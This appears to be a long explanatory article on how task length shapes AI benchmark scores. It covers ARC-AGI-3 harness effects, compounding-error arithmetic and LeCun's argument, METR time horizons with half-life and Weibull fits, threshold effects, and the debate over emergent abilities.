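# How task length in AI benchmarks shapes measured capability progress

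## What task length is and how it enters a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers give to AI models to compare them. Each problem, or item, gets its own score, and the benchmark's headline number is usually the average over all the items. Task length is the length of an item, which researchers measure in steps, text, moves or the time a skilled person would need. Models tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so the lengths of the items affect the scores. A benchmark of long tasks can rank models differently from a benchmark of short ones, and its scores can rise sharply when models first manage the length of most of its items. Since 2025, some researchers have also measured progress by how long a task a model can finish.

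### A leap on one test and a tie on another

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of abstract reasoning. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports scores of 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.4% for the earlier GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had by then reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September 2026, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in a second one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

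Broader measures hardly changed. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tie at 61 on an index that combines many tests. Astra gained about 80 rating points on a test of multi-week office projects with thousands of files, lost about as many on a test covering tasks from 44 occupations, and fell by two or three percentage points on several others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 on a second index, from the research group Epoch AI, compared with 162 for Sol. ARC Prize nevertheless called the ARC-AGI-3 result "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". It is hard to tell from that score alone whether ability jumped as well.

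A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words, parts of words or single characters. Its context window is the amount of text it can take in at one time. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which also uses tokens. An agent is a model that runs in a loop. Software called a harness or scaffold gives the model tools, carries out the action it chooses, returns the result and prompts it for the next one.

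The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to reinterpret the game each turn from a list of past moves and some brief notes, and in a long game it lost the early moves too. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and had it summarise old material rather than lose it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

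OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs of GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion. In the standard set-up, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers requested. In the set-up that preserved its working, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort, including none. Much of the gap between a poor score and a near-perfect one therefore came from how well the model could keep track of a long game. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.6 Sol still reached only 38.3% with its working preserved. Sol was also playing public games, which are easier than the private ones that Astra nearly completed.

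### Credit for part of a task

Task length also affects a benchmark score through the scoring rule. Many benchmarks use all-or-nothing scoring, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. An agent that completes nineteen of twenty steps and fails the last gets the same zero as an agent that never started. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guideline for writing tests of agents that work through typed commands, suggests something closer to a letter grade, so that a tester could see how quality trades off against time spent.

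ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit, but length still affects the score. For each level of a game that a model completes, ARC Prize divides a typical human's number of actions by the model's number and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The model has to play the levels in order, and later levels carry more weight, so a model that gets stuck on the last level of a five-level game can score at most 66.7% on that game.

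Because the score squares efficiency, a moderate gain in efficiency can produce a large gain in score. Suppose two agents both finish every level, one with 3.6 times the human number of actions and the other with 1.26 times. They would score about 8% and 63%, though the second agent is less than three times as efficient. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra got roughly these scores in the standard set-up, but the gap between them probably came mostly from how many levels each completed. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model has worked out a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

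### Units of length

Serial steps are operations that must happen in order because each uses the result of the one before. They are the natural unit of task length for theory and for artificial tasks, where the experimenter knows exactly how many steps there are. In ordinary work, nobody can say confidently where one step ends and the next begins.

Tokens are easy to count, but input and output need separate counts because they can grow at different rates. *Memento* (2025) describes an agent that answers research questions using web searches and code, and reports its token use on ten sampled questions from each level of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. From the easiest level to the hardest, input grew nearly fivefold, from 26,000 to 121,000 tokens per question, while output only about doubled, from 4,700 to 9,800.

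An obvious unit of task length is the number of cells for grid puzzles and the number of actions for games or computer work. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, counts only moves that affect the game as actions. Reasoning and tool use do not count, so a model can write ten thousand tokens between two moves without increasing its action count.

Human time, the last of the common units, is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. It applies to nearly anything, from picking a file name to repairing a program. But a task that is short in human time can be very long in tokens, as the ARC-AGI-3 games show. People who solved a game took a median of 8.1 minutes. The model, though, receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells on every turn, or 4,096 cells per screen. OpenAI notes that its models turn these grids into tokens at about one token per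 character. At that rate, a limit of 175,000 tokens holds at most 42 screens. One late level of one game takes a person about 50 actions, so that level alone could exceed the limit. Some of the notes that ARC Prize quotes from Astra's play date from frame 708 of a game, by which point the game had displayed about 2.9 million cells, which at the same rate is more tokens than most books contain.

Human time can also grow faster than the amount of text, as it did between the two earlier ARC benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people take about 30 seconds on average for tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 for tasks in ARC-AGI-2, although both use the same format of grids no larger than 30 by 30. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks take longer because they require more steps of reasoning. From ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3, human time less than doubled, while the amount of text grew enormously.

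Some comparisons depend less on the unit. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) measures the length of typed-command tasks by the size of a reference solution, and the six datasets it compares rank in the same order whether size is counted in lines, tokens or characters. But the longest dataset exceeds the second longest by 41% in lines, 50% in tokens and only 9% in characters, so a claim that one benchmark is 50% longer than another is hard to interpret without knowing the unit.

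### Length and difficulty

Difficulty is how likely a test-taker is to fail an item. Length is one cause of difficulty. Others include rare knowledge, an idea that few people would have, and perception that must be quick or precise. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, host Daniel Filan compared multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Either takes a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Timing only those who succeed would give both tasks the same length.

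Rein works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and replied that METR wanted to take expertise out of the measure. Models were by then solving olympiad mathematics that hardly anyone can do, but still failing at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein thought the number of actions a task requires came closer to capturing what the models lacked, but admitted that it is "mushy" and hard to pin down. METR's own tasks don't fully separate the number of actions from expertise either. One of them asks for two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of an old scrambling algorithm, and Rein said it depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions.

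Measured results also show that length alone does not determine how hard a task is. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on three public games with six levels each. All 10 people who tried the first game solved it, but only 6 of 12 solved the second and 2 of 12 the third. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer work, 76.3% of the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for agents, but so are 44.4% of the tasks that people find easy. Many of the tasks that are hard only for agents are short routines that require precise timing or close attention to the screen. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Because these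 tasks are similar in length, something else decided most of the outcomes.

A task can also become longer without becoming harder in any way worth measuring. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* warns test-writers against making tasks hard through wordy instructions. But it also rejects as too easy any task that an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days, so it still uses human time as a rough minimum for difficulty.

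### What counts as one task

METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. This rule prevents anyone from making a long task by combining short ones. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words for a few hidden phrases does not count as a long task either, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could each search a portion. METR's typical long task is repairing a complicated system, where each fix exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

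The rule defines what METR means by a long task, but not what makes an item long for scoring. If a benchmark bundled the thousand problems into one item and gave credit only if every answer was correct, a model with a small error rate would nearly always fail it, even though no problem depends on any other. A ten-million-word search is likewise an obstacle for a single model with a smaller context window. A low score on "long" items can therefore come from dependence between the parts or from the number of parts.

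### Human time and running time

METR states explicitly that the figure in "eight-hour task" describes the task, not how long a model worked on it, as newspaper accounts can suggest. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write a program in one go. Running time also depends on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives about 40 minutes per task for Astra and about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol in simulations on OSWorld 2.0.

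How long a task takes a person depends on who does it. METR's experts have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task with no more context than a new employee would have, so a colleague who knew the project would finish sooner. ARC Prize recruited members of the general public, so its times are not directly comparable to METR's.

With those reservations, human time shows how item length affects a benchmark score. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, from March 2025, the models of the day almost always succeeded on tasks that take a person under four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. Those models would have saturated a benchmark of three-minute tasks, meaning that their scores would have had little room to rise. On a benchmark of six-hour tasks, the same models would have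 scored near zero. METR pointed out that most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, and that the percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of progress when the items cluster at a few levels. METR's own benchmark now has too few long tasks, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Kinds of evidence

Several lines of work can help show how much of a rise in a score is due to task length. The mathematics of repeated errors gives the curve to expect if every step carries the same risk, but doesn't establish whether real models behave that way. Experiments can test this by adding steps while leaving each step unchanged, which isolates length well but requires artificial tasks. The ARC puzzles offer a natural case, including the jump in score by OpenAI's o3 model in late 2024, although larger grids may differ from small ones in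 more than size. Suites of tasks timed with human experts put years of models on one scale, but that scale mixes length with whatever else makes work slow for people. Statistical re-analyses of the same results can check whether equal distances on the scale represent equal gains. Records of real work can show whether any of these patterns hold outside tests, where tasks have no fixed boundaries and often no agreed answer.

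## The mathematics of errors over many steps

Suppose a model carries out each step of a task correctly with probability p, its step accuracy, and success on one step does not affect its success on the others. The chance of getting all n steps right is then p^n. If scoring is all-or-nothing and the model cannot fix mistakes, this is also its chance of passing an item n steps long.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how long a task a model can manage. Setting p^n equal to a required success rate s and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s). The horizon length H, the number of steps at which success falls to s, is therefore

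H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The last column below shows the result for s = 50%, rounded up to whole steps. The other columns show the chance of finishing without an error.

| Step accuracy | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

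When the step accuracy p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to minus the error rate, so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the horizon about ten times longer. A benchmark of one-step items would barely show this change. On 100 such items, a model with a step accuracy of 0.99 averages 99 correct answers, and a model at 0.999 averages 99.9. The weaker model gets a perfect score more than a third of the time. On items of 100 steps each, the same two models score 37% and 90%.

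The horizon can therefore keep growing exponentially while gains in step accuracy shrink. A horizon of 64 steps requires a step accuracy of 98.9%, 128 steps require 99.5%, and 256 require 99.7%, so each doubling requires about half as much improvement in accuracy as the previous one. Sinha and colleagues argue that flattening scores on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks. Their formula is only a starting point, since in their own experiments, step accuracy fell as a task went on.

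### LeCun's argument that language models are doomed

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same arithmetic to argue that language models were a dead end. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time and use their earlier tokens as input for the next. LeCun pictured all possible texts as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

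On Twitter, LeCun granted that training can make e smaller but maintained that only a model that is no longer autoregressive would solve the problem (the posts are reproduced in the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*). In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a Harvard lecture, he calls the problem unfixable "without a major redesign". He was still describing autoregressive models as doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

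The algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, but it assumes that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that no error can be undone. If e were 1%, a model would have a 50% chance of going wrong within about 70 tokens, a short paragraph. To have a 50% chance of getting through 10,000 tokens, it could make only one fatal error in about 14,000 tokens. Models do write coherent answers of many thousands of tokens, so either e is tiny or most wrong tokens are not fatal.

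Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, challenged the third assumption in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong. A model that reasons in writing can write a wrong estimate, notice the mistake and finish with the right answer. The probability of error then rises and falls within one answer, which cannot happen under the formula.

Another participant replied that this did not refute a stronger version of the argument. Small differences between a model's text and human text multiply with length, so a long answer drifts away from anything in the training data, and the model has seen no examples of how to recover. On this view, a model's grammar should stay correct indefinitely, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct text. Scientific papers should be much harder, because people rarely publish the thinking behind them.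 The same participant became less convinced as the discussion went on. The drift argument also gives no rate of failure, so it can't support the exponential formula by itself.

Another objection is that some tokens matter much more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) divides a text into a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, and a large remainder that grammar and context nearly determine. The paper cites a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If only 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer could go wrong, each with a 1% chance of error, the answer would be correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens had that chance of error.

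But if key tokens remain at 9% of the text as it gets longer, success still decays exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly. The decay stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume this, but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and both error rates on the same benchmark.

Even a sound version of LeCun's argument would not show that a model is unable to find a plan. As *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) observes, snowballing errors explain only how a model can fail to execute a plan while it is writing.

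### Adding repair to the formula

Repair needs one more number. Let e now be the chance of an error at each step, and let r be the share of errors that the model notices and fixes before they do lasting harm. Only the remaining errors end the attempt, so the chance of success after n steps becomes (1 − e(1 − r))^n, and

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e(1 − r))

Take a model that makes an error on 1% of steps. Without repair, its 50% horizon is 69 steps. If it repairs half its errors, the rate of fatal errors drops to 0.5% and the horizon rises to 139 steps. If it repairs nine in ten, the horizon is 693 steps, the same as for a model that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. (This ignores the extra steps that the repairs themselves take.)

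Success still decays exponentially in this version, because some errors remain fatal. The decay stops if every error can be repaired. Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a two-state model, in which the system is either on track or off track and can return at any step. If it goes off track with a probability of 1% per step and gets back with a probability of 20%, the moves in each direction balance in the long run, and the system is on track 20/21 of the time, or about 95%. It has that chance of being on track at the end of a task whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. LeCun's conclusion therefore depends less on the size of e than on whether some errors can't be repaired. A sent payment may be impossible to reverse, while a mistake in a draft proof may be fixable, especially if a program checks each line.

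The rate at which agents repair their errors is now fairly well documented. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,259 records of agents working in web browsers and desktop programs. Language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. The agents recovered unaided from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%. They recovered from 55% of errors on tasks from the OSWorld benchmark (46% to 66% across three models) and 33% on a separate set of web tasks. By the formula above, fixing half the errors only doubles the horizon, though some unrepaired errors may have been harmless. *ReflectPO* (2026) found a much lower recovery rate for Qwen3-8B, a small open model with eight billion parameters. It recovered from 19% of its faulty steps, which would lengthen its horizon by less than a quarter.

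Agents leave many errors unrepaired even though they have the information to catch them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool raised some alarm in 31% of runs, but no response removed the fault. Since the sample contains only failures, it leaves out most of the occasions when agents caught a mistake in time, so r can't be estimated from it.

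Comparing success on short and longer tasks tests the exponent directly. If errors are independent and permanent, the success rate on tasks four times as long should equal the fourth power of the rate on the short ones. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks and 22% of long ones, below the 33% that the fourth power gives. The paper attributes the shortfall to agents persisting in a mistake once they have made it. That can't be the whole explanation, because in p^n the first mistake already makes the attempt fail and later ones make no difference. For success to fall faster than p^n, a first mistake has to become more likely in long tasks, or repair has to become rarer. The average over all ten models fell more slowly than p^n, from 76% on short tasks to about 50% on long ones, compared with the 34% that the fourth power of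 the average would give. One exponent evidently does not describe all ten models, and the long tasks may also differ from the short ones in more than length.

### A half-life in human time

Nobody can count the steps in most real work, so Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), instead measured task length by the time a person would need. He assumed that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. When it is constant, the success rate falls with task length along the same curve as radioactive decay. The chance of completing a task that would take a person time t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% time horizon.

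If every step has the same, independent chance of failure, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts the ratio between horizons at different success rates. Setting 2^(−t/h) equal to the success rate s and solving for t gives t = h × ln(s)/ln(0.5), where h is the 50% horizon. For a success rate of 80%, ln(0.8) is −0.223 and ln(0.5) is −0.693, so the 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon. As a rough check, three stretches of work with an 80% chance of success each have a combined chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

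Ord compared this prediction with METR's early measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The half-life model fit the data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Human testers departed further from the model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would give them about a 6% chance at twelve hours, but their success rate was still above 20%.

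Later measurements of AI models found 80% horizons consistently shorter than the half-life model predicts. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. For GPT-5, METR's 2025 figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and about 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. For 25-minute tasks, it predicts 88% success instead of the measured 80%, so GPT-5 failed more often on fairly short tasks than a constant hazard rate implies.

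GPT-5's ratio is less certain than it looks because it depends on how one fits the curve. In METR's curve, the odds of success on a task that takes a human time t are (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. Success of 80% means odds of four to one, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 4^(−1/β). Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's published runs and obtained a β of 1.110 for GPT-5, which implies a ratio of 0.29, close to Ord's 0.32. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, which may explain part of the difference. But on METR's later and larger set of tasks, Zhao found a β above 1 for only one of the ten strongest models, so the ratio for the other nine is at most 0.25. The half-life model therefore seems to predict too high a ratio for most models, whatever the right figure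 for GPT-5.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant hazard rate and accepted a re-analysis that fits METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines wear out. The chance of success is exp(−(t/c)^k), where c sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard rate changes. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the half-life model returns, while if k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as time passes. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models, with little change as the models improved, and came to 0.37 for people.

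Under a Weibull curve, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.322^(1/k). A k of 0.6 gives 0.15, and a k of 0.67 gives 0.18, the ratio METR's figures imply for GPT-5. METR's curve can match that ratio too, so the two horizons alone don't show which curve is right. The choice of curve greatly changes the estimates at high reliability. With GPT-5's 50% horizon held at 137 minutes, the half-life model puts its 99% horizon at about two minutes. METR's curve, which also passes through the 80% horizon, gives 29 seconds, and a Weibull curve through the same two points gives 14 seconds. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

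A k below 1 can result from mixing easy and hard tasks, so it doesn't show that agents become steadier once they are well into a task. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and that the hazard rate is constant within every task. Average success is then 58% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. Under a half-life model fitted to the one-hour figure, success would be 34% at two hours and 12% at four. The average falls more slowly because the longer tasks that the agent still completes are nearly all easy ones.

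Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and Zhao proves that any curve of METR's type with β at or below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. It could equally come from tasks in which the risk rises as the work proceeds. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, because even a perfectly measured curve would fit them all.

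### Repeated runs of one task

Running an AI model several times on the same task helps test the half-life model. METR normally does six runs per task. Under the half-life model, each run of a task at the 50% horizon has a 50% chance of success, so all six runs should have the same outcome about 3% of the time. For GPT-5 on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, the predicted figure is between 3% and 7%. In fact, all its runs had the same outcome on about two-thirds of those tasks, with successes and failures about equally common.

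The pattern extends well beyond GPT-5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks and found that in 83% of the sets of runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. The expected share would be about 60% if each run's outcome were an independent draw with a probability set by the model and the task's human time. Even 60% is high, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model.

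Something other than the task could make runs agree, such as a server fault that affects several runs started together. Zhao compared runs from the same session with runs from different sessions and found no sign of extra agreement within a session, although the test would often have missed a small effect. The simplest explanation for the agreement is that tasks that take humans the same time differ greatly in how hard they are for a particular model.

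This is evidence against a single error rate for all tasks of a given length, but it doesn't show that errors within a run depend on one another. If steps differ in difficulty, p^n becomes the product of the step accuracies, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, and the steps can still be independent. One step with a 50% chance of success then lowers the success rate as much as 69 steps at 99%. A step that the model can never do makes every run fail, however reliable the model is on the rest. Adding steps and making steps harder both lower the product, so readers can't tell from the final score whether a model made an error on one of many steps it can usually do or reached a step it can't do.

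Zhao also used the agreement between runs to estimate whether the risk rises or falls within a task. For nine of the ten strongest models on METR's later set of tasks, the main analysis pointed to a rising risk, the opposite of Ord's revised view. But nobody yet knows which direction is right. The result became unclear for all ten models when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people and left out those with estimated times. The method also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, and controlled experiments have found this to be false in at least some cases.

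### What survives

The link between error rates and horizons is better supported than the assumption of a single half-life. Suppose that each task has its own constant failure rate, with the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. If a new model halves all these rates, it will do as well on two-hour tasks as the old model did on one-hour tasks. Its horizon doubles at every success rate, whatever the mix. METR's data fit this pattern. In its 2025 paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, although the 80% horizon was much shorter. The near-constant k in the Weibull fits also supports this, since it means that the curves for newer models extend to longer tasks but keep nearly the same shape.

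If a model fails a task on every run because it cannot do one of the steps, halving its rate of slips will not help. It can succeed only after it gains the missing ability. A model later than GPT-5 could reach a longer horizon by slipping less often on tasks where GPT-5's results varied, or by learning to do some tasks that GPT-5 always failed. Its 50% horizon would not show which had happened.

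## How the mix of lengths in a benchmark turns steady gains into jumps

A benchmark score depends on how many items the test has at each length as well as on the model. If w(L) is the share of items that are L steps long, and s(L) is the model's chance of completing one of them, then

score = the sum of w(L) × s(L) over all lengths L

The test's builders choose w, and only s depends on the model. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) write the score the same way in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, but use difficulty in place of length.

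This example uses Ord's half-life formula with length counted in steps instead of human minutes, so a model with a 50% horizon of H steps completes an L-step item with probability s(L) = 0.5^(L/H). Six hypothetical successive models have horizons of 125 to 4,000 steps, each twice the last. The table gives their expected scores on three benchmarks. One has only 10-step items, another only 1,000-step items, and the third equal numbers of items with 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps.

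| Horizon H | All items 10 steps | All items 1,000 steps | Even mix, 10 to 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 94.6% | 0.4% | 30.5% |
| 250 | 97.3% | 6.3% | 35.9% |
| 500 | 98.6% | 25.0% | 42.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 50.0% | 48.5% |
| 2,000 | 99.7% | 70.7% | 54.0% |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 84.1% | 60.0% |

The horizon doubles with each model, but on the 1,000-step items the first doubling adds 6 points, the third adds 25 and the fifth adds 13. Someone who saw only those scores would probably report a breakthrough around the third or fourth model. On the even mix, every doubling adds 5 to 7 points.

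### The threshold effect

Under the half-life formula, doubling the horizon replaces the success rate at any given length with its square root. One doubling can therefore add at most 25 points, from 25% to 50%, which happens when the horizon reaches the length of the items. This is the threshold effect, in which the score rises sharply as models become able to handle the length of most items. Gaps between releases make the rise look sharper. If nobody tests the model with a 500-step horizon, the score goes from 6% to 50% between two consecutive models.

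In the even mix, only a few items are near the model's limit at any time. Each tenfold range of length contains about a fifth of the items, or 20 points. Doubling the model's horizon covers 30% of a tenfold range on a log scale, so each doubling adds about 6 points, except near either end of the benchmark's range of lengths.

The half-life formula probably exaggerates the jump, since METR's measurements imply a flatter curve. On METR's curve, with slopes that match its measured 50% and 80% horizons, one doubling of the horizon adds at most 13 to 17 points on items of a single length. The score still rises fastest when the horizon is near the items' length. *A benchmark is a sensor* makes the general point that the steeper a benchmark's fitted curve, the narrower the range of ability over which its score responds.

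Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, produced a similar effect with real results by moving the pass mark. They used ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which every run earns a score, so they could apply different pass marks to the same runs. With the mark at the median human's score, the ten best recent models were statistically tied, and five models passed 39 of the 40 contests. With the mark at the human winner's score, the recent models separated into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest, so a chart using that mark would have shown almost no progress until 2026. Using six pass marks per contest separated the recent models into three groups and left no model at zero. As in the table, the remedy is to replace one threshold with several at different levels, although these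 thresholds measure quality rather than length.

### Slowdowns and blind spots

The 10-step column shows the opposite error. Each doubling of the horizon adds about half as many points as the one before, and the last two doublings together add about half a point, too little to detect on a test of 100 items. Progress appears to have stalled, although the horizon has grown 32-fold.

Scores on a test can flatten while it still has difficult items. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, Dong and colleagues found that the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked agents shrank from 19.2 points in September 2024 to 3.6 in September 2026. The best agents still failed about a fifth of the tasks. Lenient marking was part of the problem, since stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted repairs. With the corrected marks, the group tied for first place shrank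 from 23 agents to five.

Gaps between item lengths can also hide progress. If half the items had 10 steps and half had 100,000, the six models would score between 47% and 50%, and the score would climb steeply only once horizons approached 100,000 steps. Sun and colleagues prove that repeating the runs cannot reveal an improvement confined to a gap in difficulty. They used data on which models solved which items to estimate item difficulty in 25 popular benchmarks. In 10 of them, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range to be evenly spread.

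The mix of lengths can also change which model ranks first. The ranking cannot change this way in the table, because one number describes each model, but real models can have success curves that cross. Suppose model A completes 95% of short items and 20% of long ones, while model B completes 85% and 40%. A leads by 80% to 76% if four-fifths of the items are short, but B leads by 49% to 35% if four-fifths are long. Separate scores for short and long items would show that A is better on short items and B is better on long ones. For software benchmarks, *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) recommends reporting results by quartile of difficulty, since a test full of small repairs in one place can hide weakness on repairs that span several places.

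### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about sudden jumps when they compared models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models. Arithmetic was a well-known example. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 failed at three-digit addition, and then a version with 13 billion parameters could suddenly do it. (Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts in training.)

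*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed most such jumps to how answers are scored. Suppose that a model's chance p of getting each digit right rises smoothly with its size. If errors are independent and an answer counts only when every digit is right, expected accuracy on L-digit answers is p^L. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 and then to 0.9 raises accuracy from 0.2% to 8% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 3.5 to 2 to 0.5. On a test of 100 sums, the weakest of these models would usually score zero and appear unable to add.

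They tested this on the GPT-3 family, which was then available in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and the jump became a smooth improvement. When they added more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact accuracy. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. Four model sizes are few for judging whether a curve is smooth, but the effect of length is hard to explain otherwise.

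Their survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks, gives weaker support for a wider claim. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported there appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives a point if the model rates the right option most likely. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks use those two rules. Only exact match involves the length of the answer. A multiple-choice answer is a single choice, so a jump there has to come from the cut-off between options or from the model.

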